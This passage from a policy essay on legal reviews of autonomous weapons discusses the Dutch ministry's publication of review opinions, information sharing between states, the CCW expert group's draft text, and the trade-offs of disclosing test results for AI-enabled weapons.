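The Netherlands has done more than answer requests. A working group investigates each weapon and drafts an opinion for the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use, which advises the defence minister. The minister's decision binds the armed forces. Until 2019 the ministry did not publish the opinions. According to Boddens Hosang, the commission's secretary, they were not formally confidential, but officials considered them "sensitive" because they contained operational and commercial information. The government was willing then to share the commission's work with other governments.

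In 2019 the commission recommended going through all its past opinions for possible publication. After this was done, the minister received advice in 2020 to release almost all of them and to publish new ones proactively whenever possible. The opinions have been on the government website since then. The ministry acted before the Open Government Act required it to. That Act, which came into force in May 2022, treats government information as public unless an exception applies.

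The ministry can withhold information to protect national security, relations with other countries, or a manufacturer's commercial interests. Boddens Hosang says it redacted only a few opinions. Before redacting a detail, officials check whether the manufacturer or the armed forces have already made it public, since sales brochures and procurement notices reveal many such details. They can also put classified performance data in a separate annex and publish the rest. Some early redactions removed information about a weapon's components, which the commission had needed to assess risks to the soldiers handling it. A separate process now deals with those risks, so recent opinions no longer contain that information.

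The Netherlands told SIPRI in 2017 that it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions or restrictions. The conditions in an opinion are therefore likely to be more informative than the verdict, and a list of approved weapons would leave them out.

Three features of the Dutch procedure limit what outsiders can learn from the published opinions:

- **Rejections.** The reviewers warn the requesting service early if a weapon is likely to fail, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else. A weapon withdrawn at that stage may never become the subject of a published opinion, and the collection probably makes rejections look rarer than they are.
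- **Reliability.** Dutch reviews do not usually assess how reliable a weapon is, because the procurement process does so, although reviewers can take the data into account. They do consider problems with targeting. Even so, someone looking for the failure rate of an autonomous weapon could not count on finding it in the opinion.
- **Use in operations.** Reviews concern the weapon and its expected use, so they do not show where the armed forces later deployed it or whether commanders kept to the conditions.

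### Exchanges between governments

Governments share some information about their reviews with each other privately. When the United States exports a weapon, it can give the buyer some information from its review. New Zealand considers other states' reviews, and the Netherlands may give weight to a foreign government's assessment if that government explains its reasons or has a good record in such matters.

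In 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a working paper on national reviews to the CCW expert group. They explained how reviews work and what benefits they bring, and urged states to share their experience with the review process. The Dutch government was still keeping its own review opinions from the public at the time, and became open about the outcomes of its reviews only much later.

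Most exchanges have taken place in small expert meetings. SIPRI brought together officials from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in Stockholm in September 2015. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. In late 2018 the ICRC invited representatives of 13 countries to a three-day seminar in Australia.

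Australia then began a series of meetings on autonomous weapons, starting in Sydney in March 2023. Experts from eight states, including New Zealand and Norway, attended the second, in April 2024, as Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). Not all of them worked for governments. Australia held the third in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025, with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. According to the published account, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the aim of this meeting was to improve reviews through "the voluntary sharing of national practices". Government experts spent the first day explaining how their countries conduct reviews, particularly of autonomous weapons and other AI-enabled capabilities. Participants also discussed how the ICRC, civil society and academics were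 supporting national reviews.

These meetings let officials compare methods in a field where few have much experience, and outsiders can follow some of the discussion through published summaries. But few countries take part, and the people most likely to attend come from governments that already take reviews seriously. The stated aim of the 2025 meeting does not commit participants to disclose their conclusions about particular weapons.

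### What the CCW draft says about reviews

The CCW expert group has for some years supported exchange in cautious terms. Its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, said that exchanging best practices "could enhance" states' assessments. Liivoja attributes the cautious wording to the security and commercial concerns that many states had raised.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt lethal autonomous weapon systems. They should also review any later change that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or its likely effects. The draft encourages states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information. A government could follow this advice by describing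 its review procedure at a conference, without releasing any reviews.

The draft says states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected to that phrase in March because Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. The objection is right for parties to Additional Protocol I, and the phrase could suggest that reviews are optional. But the text needs consensus among CCW parties, so it also has to accommodate the United States, which Article 36 does not bind.

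The draft went through several more versions. In its comments on the July text, the ICRC urged states to keep the requirements covering a weapon's whole life cycle. It specifically mentioned testing, predictability and reliability, but not legal reviews or the exchange of information.

During the final session, Peru wanted to keep the provisions on legal reviews, including reviews of modified systems, according to a United Nations transcript. On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. He had reworded a paragraph, apparently the one on reviews, to address concerns about "varying national obligations". Armenia welcomed the continued inclusion of legal reviews, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. The group adopted its report the next day.

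## Should weapons reviews be shared?

The CCW draft encourages states to exchange practices, and most advocates of openness ask for little more, though some of their reasons would justify much fuller disclosure. A description of a review procedure can help a ministry set up its own, but it does not show whether a particular autonomous weapon is lawful, and it contains none of the test results on which a review of an AI system depends.

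### Helping other states to review weapons

Boulanin argued in 2015 that openness about procedures could become a "virtuous circle". A state that describes its procedure gives some proof that it intends to obey the law, and offers a model to states that have none. The exchange could also produce points of guidance, which would strengthen international confidence in reviews. Presumably that would bring in more states, although Boulanin does not spell this out.

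Sharing procedures is enough to help a ministry starting from nothing, which needs to know who should sit on the committee, when a weapon has to go before it and what evidence to demand. In the Lieber Institute series, Boddens Hosang gives a reason to publish conclusions too. When several states review the same product, a government can compare its findings with those of an earlier buyer, or use the earlier opinion to decide where to direct its research. He also says transparency should not become an obstacle for states only now setting up a procedure. Such a state may prefer not to start if it expects to have to publish everything.

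The available models may not suit every army. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, military practitioners and technical experts to Kyiv to discuss reviewing weapons when many different actors develop, buy and modify them, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*, a notice from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict. Sweden's delegation examines two or three weapons a year, so it is not an obvious example for a force whose units alter their own drones.

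### Sharing the work of testing

SIPRI argues that states have a strong incentive to work together to find cheaper ways of testing weapons with autonomous features. To review such a weapon, a state has to test its performance and assess the risk of losing control of it, which takes money and technical skill. Boulanin points out that states are unequally equipped to do this, so the poorer ones would gain most from cooperating.

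A description of the procedure is not much use here, because the savings come from access to test methods and results. In the invented example of the anti-radar drone, a navy that tested the updated software on 100 civilian emitters had a 37% chance of seeing no errors, even though the error rate was 1 in 100. If three navies each test it on 100 different emitters and combine their results, the chance of seeing no errors falls to about 5% (0.99^300).

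The three navies can add up their results only if they test the same version of the software in independent trials. If they all run the manufacturer's simulator, they may all miss the same faults. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the CCW expert group, warned that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. Boulanin had found in 2015 that nobody yet had a reliable way to test the most complex autonomous systems. For those systems, states might gain more from working on test methods together than from adding up results they cannot trust.

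### Confidence between rivals

A state that suspects its rival of fielding unpredictable weapons has a reason to rush its own into service. Evidence that the rival tests and reviews its weapons might ease that pressure. Wolf and colleagues say legal reviews can work as a confidence-building measure when states share information about how they conduct them.

There are precedents in arms control. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that some states have disclosed how many nuclear delivery systems they have and roughly how many warheads. She thinks exchanges about the testing of military AI could serve a similar purpose. But satellites can photograph a missile silo, while a rival cannot see from outside which version of its software a drone is running, or whether the reviewers examined that version. Publishing the review procedure would reveal even less, because a government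 can describe a careful process and then ignore it. Rivals would need conclusions and some test evidence before they had much reason to be reassured, and a government would be less willing to give these to rivals than to anyone else.

So far, the states that exchange information mostly trust each other already. Neither China nor Russia was among the eight states at the Sydney meeting of April 2024, and Wolf and colleagues describe the group as a community of "like-minded States". Marijan also cites the political scientist James Marquardt, who argues that powerful countries promote transparency for their own strategic purposes. A rival may see an invitation to share information as an attempt to learn about its weapons.

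### Checking the legal reasoning

To judge whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law, outsiders need detailed information about the system as a state has actually developed or used it. Knuckey (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems and transparency*, observes that legal debate has instead rested largely on forecasts of what these weapons will be able to do. She therefore wants states to discuss what they should disclose, to whom and why, without waiting for the wider debate on autonomous weapons to finish. Otherwise, she fears, autonomy will develop without information-sharing norms that support lawful use and democratic legitimacy.

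Knuckey's argument supports publishing the outcomes of weapons reviews and, for AI, at least some test evidence. It also extends beyond reviews, because Knuckey wants facts about how weapons are used. Boddens Hosang presents the government's side of the same argument, explaining that the Dutch defence ministry wanted more transparency to improve its accountability, its legitimacy and public support for the armed forces.

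Even an opinion with no performance figures could show whether a state thinks software that recommends targets needs a review, or whether its lawyers would reject a weapon solely because it offends the public conscience. Scholars and governments disagree on both points, and a state can reveal its position on either without helping an enemy.

### From national reviews to common limits

The ICRC has suggested that states could use their experience of reviewing existing autonomous weapons to help set international limits. For example, if several governments had approved similar air-defence guns on condition that an operator supervised them, negotiators could start from that condition. To do this, they would need to see the reviews' conclusions, including any restrictions on use.

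In an April 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates, the campaign group Article 36 said that states had mostly called for exchanging procedures and building national capacity. They tended not to discuss the review outcomes that could help them agree on what to permit. The group also doubts that outcomes would settle much, since one state's review sets no legal standard for others. An approval can also become a precedent for further approvals, so a collection of permissive reviews might make it harder to agree on limits.

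### Secrets, suppliers and candour

The most serious objection is military. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system functions could help malicious actors poison its data or interfere with its operation. Boddens Hosang replies that armies overestimate how much of their equipment is secret. The fact that they own a weapon is usually less sensitive than how they use it in a particular operation, and reviews deal only with the former. Redaction or a classified annex can protect any sensitive details.

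Suppliers' secrets are harder to deal with because the government does not own them. Other states also restrict some details, for example through a security classification or the export controls in the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations. A government that buys American weapons might therefore be unable to publish its reviews in full, even if it wanted to. Boddens Hosang would withhold only the restricted details, because the sale itself is normally public and consumer-safety laws often oblige companies to disclose facts about their products.

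That reply applies better to ammunition than to software. In September 2026 Turkey's delegate told the CCW expert group that the group's report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Few advocates of sharing reviews need to ask for that much. A reviewer who has examined the training data can say publicly whether it covered the climate, terrain and civilian traffic where the army expects to fight, without releasing the data.

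Some states argue that legal reviews might compromise their arms exports. According to the ICRC, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov of the Russian Association of International Law answered at the Sanremo round table that reviews also serve those states' interests because they foster confidence and transparency. His argument is persuasive for a weapon that passes review without conditions. Publishing a finding that a weapon is unsafe near towns could reduce its maker's sales, although foreign buyers need that finding most.

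Publication may also make lawyers more cautious. A reviewer who would tell a minister privately that a weapon is barely lawful might write something blander for the public. The government could protect internal discussion by publishing the final opinion but not the drafts or minutes. Even then, reviewers might move their frank advice into informal warnings before any opinion exists, like the ones Dutch reviewers already give. Boddens Hosang says that in the Dutch experience the benefits of transparency "far outweigh any concerns or hesitations", but he does not discuss whether the opinions became less candid.

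### Partial disclosure of AI reviews

Redaction works well if the secret is separate from the legal argument. Officials can delete the chemical composition of a shell, and readers can still follow why it does not cause unnecessary suffering. But with an AI weapon, the failure rates are often the reason for the conditions on its use. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that recognises civilians reliably only at low speed and in good weather. An enemy who reads those conditions learns to attack in fog, but a state that deletes them shows readers only that the vehicle passed its review.

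Some figures are more dangerous to share than others. An enemy gains little from knowing that the anti-radar drone wrongly strikes 2 in every 1,000 civilian emitters. But if a breakdown showed that the drone mistakes one make of fishing-boat radar for a military one, the enemy could buy a few of those radars and set them out as decoys. Unfortunately, an outside lawyer would also want the breakdown, because the average can be very misleading.

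A state could instead disclose how it tested the weapon without giving the results. It could publish the number of trials, whether they took place in the field or in simulation, whether the manufacturer ran them, and what kind of software update triggers new tests. Readers would know the evidence was thin if the navy had tested its updated drone on only 100 emitters. An enemy would learn something about the navy's standards but little about how to deceive the drone. This seems to be the best available compromise for public disclosure.

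Allies can exchange even the sensitive results, so they are the natural partners for pooling tests. However, Marijan finds it unclear how willing allies are to be that open. Their exchanges also do not help the public or reassure a rival.

Confidential scrutiny at home could cover everything. In the Netherlands, members of parliament can read some restricted documents if they agree not to disclose them or refer to their contents in public debates. A member who finds a serious fault therefore cannot tell voters about it. Members may also lack expertise. Marijan draws on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argue that transparency produces accountability only if the people looking have the skills and motivation to provide oversight. A member who reads a table of error rates may not notice that the tests left out the hardest cases. Even an engineer cannot always explain the errors, because some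 methods of explaining a complex model rely on a simpler one that only approximates it.

An independent body with its own engineers would be better placed. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, working with the campaign group Article 36, looked for lessons in how the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. The initial findings favoured having independent bodies enforce compliance, conducting new reviews when evidence of harm appears, and publishing certain results or processes. The comparison is imperfect because no enemy tries to make a medicine fail, but regulators in all these fields have to handle uncertain risks to people's health and safety.

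Marijan expects external evaluation of military AI to remain difficult because states will keep the systems highly classified. She aims more modestly for "translucency" in the uses that most affect global security. On accidents, the draft before the GGE on LAWS in December 2025 was even more modest. It required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL, but did not require them to tell anyone outside.

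### Has sharing changed what states do?

The evidence is thin and supports the early steps of Boulanin's argument better than the later ones. He expected exchange to produce guidance, and Wolf and colleagues report that the community formed around the Sydney meetings has contributed to work on elements of good practice for reviewing autonomous weapons. But they also call the practice of reviewing weapons "far from universal". Estonia and Finland had formalised their procedures by 2024, the kind of change Boulanin hoped for, but the timing alone does not show that other states' openness caused it.

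The clearest change in disclosure is the Dutch decision to publish, and its causes seem to have been mainly domestic. The ministry had committed to greater transparency in a 2018 white paper, and parliament was working on a new access-to-information law. Earlier Dutch support for exchanges between governments had not led to publication by itself.

There is even less evidence that sharing reviews would lead to safer or more lawful weapons, so that claim still rests on expectation. The ICRC has recommended that states consider telling others when a weapon fails a review. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 found no evidence that any state had done this, and a lack of evidence that reviews had prevented states from adopting problematic weapons. Outsiders rarely hear about a weapon that a confidential review has stopped, so this does not prove that reviews are ineffective.

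### Can reviews take the place of new rules?

Liivoja and Sean Watts, introducing the Lieber Institute series, describe a split over autonomous weapons. Many people think existing law, including weapons reviews, is inadequate and that states must make new law, while many others think it would be more useful to clarify existing law. Publishing reviews would be a good way to clarify the law, because they show how a government applies a general rule to a real weapon.

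Russia has strongly defended existing law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records its delegate as seeing no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions. He said IHL fully applied to weapons that use AI, expected autonomous weapons to bring large humanitarian advantages, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. At an earlier CCW meeting, a state called weapons reviews a process developed "exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". This argument has some merit, because even if a treaty sets a general limit on autonomous weapons, somebody still has to examine the error rate of a particular version of the software.

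The ICRC agrees that robust reviews are essential, but does not agree that they can replace international limits. At the same preparatory meeting, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Two reviewers could examine the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, and publishing both reviews would show the disagreement without resolving it.

The campaign group Article 36 welcomes better and more transparent reviews but criticizes relying on them. It argues that only the states that want autonomous weapons would review them, while everyone else would live with the consequences and have no formal way to object. Reviewers also assess weapons one at a time, so they could approve a long series of systems without anyone deciding whether humans should give up so much control over the use of force. The group thinks governments should negotiate that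 decision together rather than leave it to a small team made up mostly of lawyers.

This seems right about the larger political question, and some states with experience of reviews appear to agree. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Belgium and New Zealand were among the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations before the November 2026 conference. States that argue for relying on existing law would also be more convincing if they showed how they apply it. At the September meeting, the Russian delegate did not mention weapons reviews or describe how Russia checks its own systems.

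Even under a treaty, states would need to share their weapons reviews. If they agreed that autonomous weapons may strike only military objectives by nature, each government's own reviewers would still decide whether a target profile met that test. The other parties would have little way of checking the decision without reading the reasons for it.
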